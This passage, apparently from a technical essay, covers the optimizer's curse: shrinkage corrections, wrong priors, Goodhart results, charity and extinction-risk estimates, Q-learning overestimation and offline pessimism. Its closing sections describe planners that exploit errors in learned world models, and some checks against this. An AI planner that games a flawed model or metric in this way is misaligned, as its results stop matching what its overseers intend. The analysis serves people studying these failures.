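Berman and colleagues compared nine methods, including most of those above, on seven measures of performance. These covered the bias and average squared error of the winner's estimate, how often confidence intervals contained the true value, and regret. They used the simple two-treatment simulations and a more realistic one built from data on Optimizely, a platform where companies test versions of their websites.

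In this simulation, 63.3% of visitors respond to the standard version of a page. Each new version has an 82% chance of having no effect. Otherwise its effect is random, with an average close to zero and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Each experiment divides 5,700 visitors among 2 to 10 versions.

| Goal | Method that did best |
|---|---|
| Least bias in the winner's estimate | Cross-fitting with few versions; shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive with more |
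| Smallest average squared error | Shrinkage with few versions, the bootstrap with more |
| Accurate confidence intervals | The hybrid method and the researchers' own method, based on empirical likelihood |
| Least regret | Choosing by the raw averages |

Theory predicts the result for regret when visitors are divided evenly, because the estimates are then about equally noisy. The result is not evidence about cases like the ten options, where the errors differ by a factor of 50.

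Shrinkage was at a disadvantage in the two-treatment simulations because it had to estimate the prior variance from a single gap between two averages. When that gap is smaller than about 1.4 standard errors, the formula sets the prior variance to zero and gives both treatments the same value. This happens 68% of the time when the treatments are equally good, but it can also happen when they differ, which removes a real difference from the estimates.

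Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, had much more to go on, since the company can estimate its prior from a large collection of past experiments. They were worried about the opposite problem, that a few changes have unusually large effects and that ordinary shrinkage cuts those too much. Their hybrid shrinkage (unrelated to the hybrid method for winners) gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate. With a prior mean of zero, the variance is

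(V² + τ²)/4

If τ and σ are both 1, the two kinds of shrinkage give these corrected estimates:

| Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

Hybrid shrinkage never lowers an estimate by more than 0.9 in this example, and it barely changes the most extreme estimates. This is sensible if extreme estimates usually reflect real effects, but not if they usually reflect errors. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when the true effects followed the assumed normal prior, as expected, and hybrid shrinkage did better when they didn't.

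The researchers then used 167 real experiments, each with about 940 experimental units, that Meta had repeated on a new sample. They treated the second result as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far each method's estimate was from it.

| Method | Average absolute error, × 1,000 | Share of 90% intervals that contained the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
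| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

The interval figures come from *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The real improvement is probably larger, because the second results contain unpredictable errors of their own.

It's less clear how much of the improvement came from removing the optimizer's curse. Absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, and shrinkage makes noisy estimates more accurate even when nobody selects a winner. The raw intervals also contained the second result slightly more often than they should have, which would be surprising if selection had badly inflated the estimates in this sample.

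## When the prior or the error estimates are wrong

Meta could check its corrections because it had run 167 experiments twice. Most decision-makers have no second result to compare with, so they have to guess how widely the true values vary and how large the errors are. The proof that corrected estimates lead to no disappointment on average holds only if those guesses are right.

### Underestimated errors

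In Yudkowsky's ten-option example, correct shrinkage turned the highest estimate among the bad options, which averages 96, into −2.8. The errors in those options' estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Now suppose the chooser thinks it is only 10. She gives their estimates a weight of 225/(225 + 100) = 0.69 instead of 0.02, so the 96 becomes

−5 + 0.69 × (96 + 5) ≈ 65

The best-looking good option still has a corrected estimate of about 12, so the bad option wins easily. Smaller misjudgments also do damage:

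| Assumed standard deviation of the bad options' errors | Weight | Corrected value of an estimate of 96 | Chance that a bad option ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 0.02 | −2.8 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 15 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 31 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 65 | 88% |

Without any correction, a bad option ranks first 90% of the time. If a chooser understates the error tenfold, the correction barely improves her choice, and her expected disappointment is still about 84. Overstating the same error would do her no harm, because the bad options would stay near the prior mean of −5.

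The mistake is especially harmful when it affects only a few options. Suppose an analyst compares 100 options whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She believes that every estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, but for ten of the options it is really 3. She therefore gives all 100 estimates a weight of 0.5. One of the ten options with larger errors ranks first about three quarters of the time. If its estimate is 5, she corrects it to 2.5, but an option with that estimate and that much error is worth only 0.5 on average.

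If she had known about the larger errors, she would have discounted those ten estimates heavily. After a correction, the highest-ranked options are the ones whose errors the analyst has underestimated the most, and these are not necessarily the noisiest.

### Priors that are too wide or too optimistic

The weight depends only on the ratio between the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, so a prior that is ten times too wide distorts the weight in the same way as an error estimate that is ten times too small. If Yudkowsky's chooser used a prior with a standard deviation of 150 instead of 15, the 96 would again become 65.

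*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that a chooser's prior will generally be wider than the real distribution of true values, so some of the bias survives the correction. Wide priors are tempting because they seem to admit ignorance. In the earlier pool of 100 options, where true values vary as much as errors do, the option with the highest estimate is worth 1.77 more than a typical one on average. A chooser who thinks true values vary twice as much as they do will expect 2.84, and one who thinks they vary half as much will expect only 0.71. Both still choose the right option, because all the errors have the same spread.

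When the chooser knows more about some options than others, a wide prior can make her choice worse than a random one. Suppose she wants the coin that lands heads most often. She knows that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. She also has twenty new coins. All of them are fair, but she doesn't know this and considers every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely for each. She flips each new coin ten times. Under her prior, a coin that lands heads k times out of ten has an expected frequency of (k + 1)/12. She therefore prefers a new coin with seven heads to the known coin, because its expected frequency is 0.67.

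A fair coin has a 17% chance of landing heads at least seven times in ten tosses, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of the twenty new coins will do so. She therefore picks the best coin only 2% of the time, compared with about 5% if she had chosen at random. Adding more new coins makes her even less likely to pick the best one. A hierarchical model would help, because she could see from the twenty results together that the new coins hardly differ.

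A prior can also have the wrong mean. If the prior mean is too high, the corrected estimate is too high by 1 − w times the error, so the error hardly affects precise estimates but carries over almost fully to noisy ones. Suppose Yudkowsky's chooser raises her prior mean from −5 to 20. The corrected estimates of the good options rise by 0.4 and those of the bad options by 24. A bad option then nearly always ranks first, because its estimate is too noisy to offset the high prior mean.

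### An error that all the options share

Suppose an oil company's development plans for one field are worth 10 on average, but the company has overestimated the oil in the ground, which adds 6 to every plan's estimate. The estimates average 16. An analyst who uses their average as her prior mean will shrink them toward 16, and her corrected figures will still be 6 too high on average. She can't detect the error from the spread of the estimates, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the spread.

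She can detect the problem only with information from outside the list. Suppose that plans for past fields were worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between field averages, and that mistakes about the oil typically shift the estimates by 6. If the plans' individual errors cancel out, real differences between fields account for 4/(4 + 36), or a tenth, of the variation in the average estimate, and her best guess for the value of the average plan at this field is 10.6.

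Treating a shared error as independent causes the opposite problem. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a variance of 1, but three quarters of the error variance is shared. The correct weight for the estimated differences between options is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because the shared part cancels out when options are compared. An analyst who overlooks this will use 0.5 and understate the real differences.

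If the shared mistake affects only some of the options, it also changes the ranking. For example, if half the plans were based on an overestimate of how well a new drilling method works, all of them would move up the list.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The shrinkage formula also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, so very large ones almost never occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the formula can give wrong estimates even when the chooser knows both variances exactly.

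Suppose the true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a bell curve in the middle, but far from the center, doubling the size of an error divides the chance of exceeding it by only about eight. The errors have a variance of 3, so the formula gives every estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

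| Estimate | Shrinkage formula | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

An estimate of 20 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 15, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 20. A true value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than one near 0, but an error of 15 is only about three times as common as an error of 20. Under the correct posterior, nearly all of the estimate is therefore error.

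A linear rule multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior mean by the same weight, so it ranks an estimate of 20 above an estimate of 3. The correct posterior would favor the option estimated at 3. This reversal resembles Denrell and Liu's result and has a similar cause. Errors from a t distribution behave like normal errors whose typical size varies from option to option, and an extreme estimate suggests that the option's typical error is large.

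If the chooser swaps the two distributions, so that the true values are heavy-tailed and the errors are normal, an option estimated at 20 is worth 19.8. The estimates have the same distribution in both cases, because each is the sum of one draw from each distribution. Even with millions of estimates, she could not tell whether the option is worth 0.2 or 19.8 without separate information about the errors.

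#### What happens as selection gets stricter

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) examines what happens when someone accepts only options with estimates above a threshold t, then keeps raising t. Taking the best of an ever longer list has a similar effect. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact conditions. Here the estimate is V = μ + X, where the error X is independent of the true value μ, and μ has a finite mean.

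- The expected true value E[μ | V > t] grows without limit if μ has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t rises. Normal errors meet this condition.
- The expected true value falls back to E[μ], the average of all the options, if X is subexponential and t^p × P(μ > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1.

An error distribution is subexponential if P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent errors. This means that when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. If true values and errors are normally distributed instead, a high estimate most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, so stricter selection keeps raising both.

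The requirement that p exceed 1 matters when both tails are heavy. Suppose P(μ > t) shrinks like 1/t^a and P(X > t) like 1/t^b. The gain vanishes only if a > b + 1. If a lies between b and b + 1, error produces most of the extreme estimates, but the few good options among them are so valuable that their average true value still rises without limit.

Some selection helps even when the gain eventually vanishes. In the table, options with an estimate of 3 are worth 1.00 on average, compared with 0 for an option picked at random. The best threshold depends on the error distribution, which the chooser may not know.

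Thomas and Kwa call the vanishing gain "catastrophic". A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that ending up no better off than without selection is hardly a catastrophe. The objection is fair as long as the errors are independent of the true values, because an option with a higher true value then has a better chance of passing the threshold, and selection can't do worse on average than a random choice.

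When errors are not independent of true values, choosing the option with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. In Yudkowsky's example, the bad options have larger errors than the good ones, and taking the highest raw estimate gives −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random choice. A review published with Thomas and Kwa's post calls independence implausible in most applications, since an estimate usually tracks the true value in familiar cases but may not elsewhere.

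Kwa and colleagues show that light tails and unbiased estimates are not enough either to ensure that stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit. In their example, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options are estimated without error. Nearly all the very high estimates then belong to mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value of the options that pass a threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because the better mediocre options are more likely to pass, but that still means stricter selection can't raise it without limit.

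### The dispute over comparing charities

Philanthropists often have to compare options without knowing the prior or the error distribution. GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities, estimates how much good a donation to each would do. In 2011 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such estimates literally. He thought people needed to adjust them toward a prior, but could rarely do this reasonably with a formal calculation. He said most people who tried lowered their estimates far too little, even when their adjustments looked very conservative. He preferred to state his prior as an openly intuitive judgment, because it drew on many more cases than he could name, and to let others challenge it.

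Later that year, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, and for most of that time he was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses.

Smith accepts that the correction may work very well for an organization with plenty of data on its past estimates and the actual results. Philanthropists seldom have such data, because few charitable programs have rigorously measured their effects and some causes are too new to have a record. He therefore calls the Bayesian solution a "wrong-way reduction", a term from David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions* for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve.

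He also rejects the usual substitutes for data, such as treating all possibilities as equally likely. This works for someone who knows that a friend is waiting one block away but not in which direction, though not for someone who wants to know whether tripling the dose of a vitamin more than triples its benefit. He writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." He rejects Karnofsky's intuitive prior too. He argues that anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, so Karnofsky's reluctance to calculate suggests that his intuitions were never really a prior.

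Smith's main example is deworming, the mass treatment of children for parasitic worms. GiveWell's case for it rests on follow-ups to a single study, which suggest that treated children earn much more as adults. The children in that study had far heavier infections than most children who receive treatment today. The study also used an unusual method of randomization, and none of the measured improvements in health easily explained the gain in income. To estimate the effect of a current program from this study, GiveWell has to give numerical answers to several questions that it can't answer with much confidence.

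Critics replied that a chooser can always state a prior, revise it as she learns, and average over several priors if more than one seems reasonable. They also pointed out that shrinkage doesn't change the order of equally uncertain options, so the curse affects the choice only when some options are better understood than others. Smith answered that poorly understood projects are not all equally uncertain, and that nobody knows how uncertain each one is.

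The ten options support Smith on this last point. Their ranking depended on the assumed size of the errors, and understating the larger errors by a factor of about three was enough to put a bad option first more than half the time. Stating a prior doesn't reveal how large the errors are. But the critics are right that avoiding explicit probabilities doesn't help. Smith himself says that the curse also affects informal judgments, and a donor who goes by gut feeling still chooses the option that feels best.

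### Simulated charities

*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Half are "grounded", with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 50, and half are "speculative", with a standard deviation of 200.

A speculative charity has the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Ignoring all the speculative charities would save nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest raw estimate. With a prior mean of zero, the shrinkage formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needs a raw estimate four times as high to tie with a grounded one. Choosing by the corrected estimates saves more lives than any other strategy titotal tried.

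The correction does so well because it uses the same spreads that generated the data. An evaluator who thought the speculative estimates were as precise as the grounded ones would give every charity a weight of 0.8 and choose as if she had made no correction. titotal acknowledges that real evaluators see neither the true effects nor the errors, and may not know how the errors correlate or what shape the distributions have. A bad correction could therefore make the ranking worse.

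GiveWell makes a correction of this kind for deworming, multiplying the study's income effect by 0.13 because it doubts that the result would hold up. Applying a general correction for the curse as well would risk counting the same doubt twice. titotal worries that GiveWell still adjusts each charity separately and ignores that it picks the best of many. Dawid's argument implies that separate adjustments are enough if they are the right size. But GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments are correct, because it typically can't observe the true values.

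In follow-up simulations, titotal varied the assumptions for a list of 30 speculative charities.

- Blanket pessimism is a poor remedy. To cancel the curse, the evaluator would have to underestimate every charity by about 350 lives, although the best one saves only about 200.
- Better research can be worth a lot. Cutting the errors from 200 to 50 raises the number of lives that the chosen charity saves per million dollars from 85 to 181. A donor with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on that research and still save as many lives with what was left.
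- Splitting the money among the top few charities reduces the disappointment, but it usually saves fewer lives. It helped when one charity had errors ten times as large as the rest and the evaluator didn't know it.

The last result suggests that diversification can protect a donor against an error she has underestimated. It didn't help in another simulation, where the size of the errors varied gradually from one charity to the next.

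### Estimates of the risk of human extinction

Estimates of the risk of human extinction are much more uncertain than estimates of what charities achieve. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey that asked AI experts to estimate the chance of extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), also by titotal, simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times rarer. The researcher's errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. In the median simulation, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was 60,000 times too high.

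Most of this figure follows from the assumed size of the errors. The largest of 100 normal errors averages 2.51 standard deviations, which is five orders of magnitude here, or a factor of 100,000. The estimates are also biased in the usual sense. An estimate is as likely to be 100 times too high as 100 times too low, but the average of those two estimates is 50 times too high. So even the estimate for a threat picked at random would be too high on average, though its median would be right.

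The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to about 1,000. Each additional order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies the median overestimate by roughly 100. When titotal made half the threats less uncertain, with errors of one order of magnitude instead of two, the leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous. For comparison, titotal notes that the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war.

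A reader objected that the result came entirely from the choice of parameters, because the true probabilities varied too little and the errors too much. titotal reran the model with a wider range of true probabilities and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100. The reader was still right to question the prior, which is the argument's main weakness. The original model gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Someone who starts from that prior will dismiss almost any high estimate as error, and nobody can check the prior against a record of past extinctions. titotal thinks the power law is the part of the argument most likely to be wrong.

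Disagreement among experts is also an imperfect guide to the size of their errors. It doesn't reflect mistakes they all share, and it overstates the error in their average because some individual mistakes cancel out. titotal doubts that discussion removes the remaining errors, citing a forecasting tournament in which participants rarely changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading one another.

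Critics also object that the model leaves out evidence about particular threats. They say that people worried about AI before anyone ranked it against other dangers, and that researchers with different backgrounds reached similar conclusions. titotal replies that these groups influenced one another and may have passed on the same early overestimate. The model can't settle this disagreement, because it treats the errors as independent and includes no evidence beyond the estimates. But if the error is two orders of magnitude, it is far too large to ignore when someone quotes the number at the top of a list.

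### What a chooser can still check

An evaluator who doesn't know the right prior can calculate how wrong her assumed prior would have to be to change her choice. Suppose the estimates are 250 lives for a grounded charity and 500 for a speculative one, with the same prior and errors as in titotal's model. The corrected estimates are 200 and 100. The speculative charity would win only if its errors had a standard deviation below about 122 instead of 200, or if the prior mean were above 167 instead of zero. The evaluator doesn't need to know either number exactly, only whether it is above or below the threshold. If she can't tell, she has a reason to do more research before she commits.

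Smith recommends looking for options that do well under several models. His example is giving people insecticide-treated nets to prevent malaria. Randomized trials show that the nets reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where programs distribute them, and separate evidence supports the steps in between, such as fewer mosquito bites leading to fewer cases. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, successful forecasting systems also combine several models so that no single one, especially a weak one, carries too much weight.

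Using independent models reduces the error, and their disagreements help to measure it. If two models have independent errors of the same typical size, the standard deviation of the difference between their estimates is √2 times that of each model's error. Estimates that typically differ by about 14 therefore imply an error of about 10 in each model. This method misses mistakes that both models share. Choosing the option that looks good under the most models is still selection, so that count will also tend to overstate how good the winner is.

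Past results are the best check because they can reveal errors that comparing estimates cannot. An analyst can plot the results of past projects against their original estimates and fit a straight line. If the normal model holds, the slope of the line estimates the weight w. This works even if she has results only for projects her firm approved, provided that approval depended only on the estimates. In that case, selection doesn't change the average result among projects with the same estimate.

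But she needs a fair number of projects. If the results scatter around the line by as much as the estimates vary, 30 projects give a standard error of about 0.18 for the slope. That is enough to distinguish a weight of 0.36 from 1, but not from 0.6. The results must also come from outside the model that made the choice because, as Bastani et al. (2026) point out, the model would leave its own errors uncorrected.

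Where nobody has measured results, Smith suggests funding some projects whose effects will show up soon, partly to learn how far to trust the models. For extinction risk, titotal proposes testing researchers on a similar ranking problem with known probabilities to see how far off their top estimates are.

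## Agents that plan with learned values and learned models

A program that learns a video game by trial and error chooses an action many times a second, each time picking the one with the highest estimated value. It also calculates many of its estimates from other estimates, so an overestimate can spread from one action to others.

### How Q-learning spreads overestimates

Watkins introduced Q-learning, a widely used method for this kind of learning, in 1989. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each situation, or state, s. This value is the total reward that the program can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. For each step of delay, the program multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) toward

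r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the new state. The second term is a forecast of everything that happens after the current step. It uses the highest estimate in the new state, so it is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose there are no rewards, so every action is worth 0. Each state has ten actions, the discount factor is 0.99, and each round of updates adds a new normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every estimate. The highest of ten such errors averages 0.154, so the first round makes the estimates 0.99 × 0.154, or about 0.15, too high on average. Each later round starts from these inflated estimates, so an average bias of b before a round becomes 0.99 × (b + 0.154) after it. The bias reaches about 1.5 after ten rounds and 9.7 after a hundred, and it levels off at 15.2, where discounting removes as much in each round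 as taking the maximum adds. With a discount factor of 0.9 it would level off at 1.4, so the problem is worst for programs that look far ahead.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained this mechanism 13 years before the optimizer's curse had a name. They wanted to know why Q-learning often failed when it stored its estimates in a neural network or another approximate form instead of an exact table. They assumed that the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, each update is then too high by

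γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Overestimates change the ranking of the actions only if they are larger for some actions than for others, but a small difference can be enough. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, being 59 steps away is worth only slightly more than being 60 steps away, so a small overestimate of the second value can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and a path of 60 steps, Q-learning should fail if ε is above about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

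They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best method of approximation, the robot failed to learn at all when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. They expected less trouble in games where only a few moves are good, because fewer moves then have values close to the highest.

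### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a starker example from roulette, in which a program can place any of 170 bets or walk away. Nearly all the bets lose about five cents per dollar on average, so it should walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced this to about $9.60, which was still high enough that the program would keep betting.

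His remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and learn them from separate experiences. To update A, the program finds the action a* that A ranks highest in the new state, but takes the value of that action from B:

r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

To update B, it swaps the roles. This applies sample splitting inside every update.

The double estimator is also biased, but downward. B gives an unbiased estimate of the value of the action that A selected. The update requires the value of the best action, however, and A sometimes selects a worse one, so the estimate is too low by the expected regret. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by 0.22 on average. With a second, equally precise set of estimates, the double estimator falls 0.32 below it on average. If all the actions are equally good, as in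 the ten-action example, there is no regret and so no bias.

#### Results on Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver studied DQN, a program that used a neural network to learn Atari games from the screen image. In the six games they charted, DQN consistently estimated higher rewards than its policy went on to earn. The games had no randomness, so these errors came from the network's approximations and not from luck. In two games the overestimation was extreme, and the scores fell when it began.

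They also proved that overestimation doesn't require random or independent errors. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, with a root-mean-square size of e, the highest estimate is too high by at least e/√(m − 1). For ten actions, that is e/3.

DQN already kept an older copy of its network to make learning more stable. The three researchers let the current network select the action and the older copy evaluate it. This version, Double DQN, gave much more accurate estimates and much higher scores on several games. The higher scores matter because optimism can help learning, as it does in bandit algorithms. But the overestimates in Q-learning appear only after the program has updated its estimate of an action's value, which van Hasselt and his colleagues call "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

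Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from evaluating it, because the older copy of the network that it uses for evaluation shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two sets of estimates that update each other, as in the original method. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better overall results across 57 Atari games. Two outputs on one shared network performed more reliably than two separate networks, although the errors of separate networks would seem to be more independent.

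### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program that plays a game eventually tries the actions it overrates, and the poor results lower its estimates of those actions. But a hospital can't let a program experiment on patients, so the program has to learn from existing records. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

Some actions may not appear in the records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a simple table never updates the value of such an action, but the maximum can still select it if its arbitrary starting value is high. A neural network estimates the action's value by generalizing from other actions, and it too can produce a high value that nothing corrects.

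Suppose ten actions are equally good. The records cover three of them well, so the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other seven don't appear in the records, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One of these seven ranks first about 99% of the time, and the highest estimate is about 1.35 too high on average. Q-learning passes this excess back to earlier states, including states that the records cover thoroughly. More records of the same three actions would not reduce it.

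#### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The usual remedy is pessimism, which replaces each estimate with a figure that the true value probably exceeds. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the value Q̂(s, a) of every action from the data.
2. Calculate a penalty Γ(s, a) large enough that the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by more than this amount. The penalty is larger for actions with less data.
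3. Choose the action with the highest value of Q̂ − Γ, and use these reduced values when updating earlier states.

For example, suppose a hospital has records of three treatments for the same condition. A standard penalty for a success rate based on n patients is √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)), where k is the number of treatments and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the rates is off by more than its penalty. Here k is 3 and δ is 5%.

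| Treatment | Patients | Recovery rate | Penalty | Rate after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60% | 7.7 points | 52.3% |
| B | 100 | 65% | 15.5 points | 49.5% |
| C | 4 | 100% | 77.4 points | 22.6% |

The raw rates favor C, which has been lucky or excellent with four patients. The pessimistic rule chooses A.

A short proof shows what the rule guarantees. Let c be the chosen option and j any other option, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Then

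μ_c ≥ V_c − Γ_c ≥ V_j − Γ_j ≥ μ_j − 2Γ_j

The first step holds because V_c is at most Γ_c too high, the second because c has the highest reduced estimate, and the third because V_j is at most Γ_j too low. The chosen option can be worse than j by no more than twice j's penalty. This is true however badly the program has misjudged the other options, as long as their penalties are large enough to cover the errors. The chosen option is also worth at least its reduced estimate, so the hospital won't be disappointed.

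In a task with many steps, the program subtracts a penalty at every step, and the bound adds up the penalties along the path that the comparison policy would take. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the result as being able to compete with any policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, the corresponding guarantees require the data to cover every policy the program might consider.

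The guarantee is weak for options with little data. If treatment C really cures 90% of patients, the hospital's cure rate with A is about 30 percentage points lower than it could be, and the hospital will never discover the mistake from its records as long as it keeps choosing A. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which looks for an alternative to pessimism, shows that the penalty can be severe, because the classic form amounts to assuming that any action missing from the data earns the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, such an action is valued at −100.

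Shrinkage would only move the estimate for treatment C toward the average treatment, while a penalty can push it far below that average. The penalty is safer if the hospital has no trustworthy prior, but it makes the hospital pass over more good treatments if untested treatments are usually decent.

Both methods require knowing how large the errors are. For a hospital, the number of patients helps estimate this. There is no equivalent count for a neural network trained on a million similar situations but none exactly like the present one.

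### Plans that exploit a learned world model

Some programs learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner then tests sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. It can consider thousands of plans without moving a robot, but it may run into an error in the model with each one.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how well a planner's plans work as its search goes on. In their main test, a program had to find its way through a door in a wall. The planner used the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences, keeping the 30 whose predicted end was closest to the goal, and sampling new sequences resembling those 30. It normally repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan to see whether it really worked.

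| Rounds of search | Share of the 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted result kept improving while the actual result got worse. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point during the search.

The damage varied widely across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, including two where it failed on none. Searching longer inside a learned model is therefore not always harmful, but you can't tell from the predictions alone when it is.

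#### Whether a program can tell which plans to distrust

One safeguard is to penalize plans that take the model into situations unlike its training data. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an influential method, MOPO, which trains several models and reduces the reward of an imagined step in proportion to their uncertainty. This applies pessimism to a world model. It works if uncertainty is high wherever the model is badly wrong, including on the plans that the search selects.

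The novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tested did poorly on those plans. They tested how well each score separated later plans that failed from later plans that still worked, using problems the planner had solved at some point. On their measure, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example got 0.47 on the wall task and 0.46 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The best of the other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63. The planner had searched for plans whose predicted future looked like success, so the predicted futures of bad plans looked as normal as those of good ones.

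Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on the wall task from 52% to 37%. It did not change the share on the cube task, because nearly all the actions were already within that range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions in sequences whose effects the model mispredicted.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) also argues that a model's uncertainty fails as a signal of risk. In one of its tests, increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the mean squared error of the model's predictions by a factor of 3.4, but the planner earned no more reward. The smallest dataset may already have been good enough for the task, but even then, average accuracy was a poor guide to how well the planner would do.

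Not every study finds that a stronger search exploits the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. Planning 10 steps ahead, all of them predicted about 2.1 more reward than they received. At 30 steps the gap was about 2.5, again with little difference between planners. Much of this optimism probably comes from the program's long-term values rather than the search, because the program learned those values in a way that deliberately favors good outcomes over average ones.

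#### Repairs

Tian and colleagues found a check that works better than novelty scores. They trained a small network to infer the actions taken between two consecutive states, then applied it to the states that the world model predicted for each plan. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the model has predicted a movement that the planned actions would not normally produce, so the planner lowers the plan's score.

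On the wall task, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. It added at most about 3% to the planning time on any of the three world models. The failing plans on the wall task exploited a flaw in the training data, where the recorded positions did not match the images. Fixing the data and retraining the model raised success to 82%, so the check provided most of the improvement that a better model would have.

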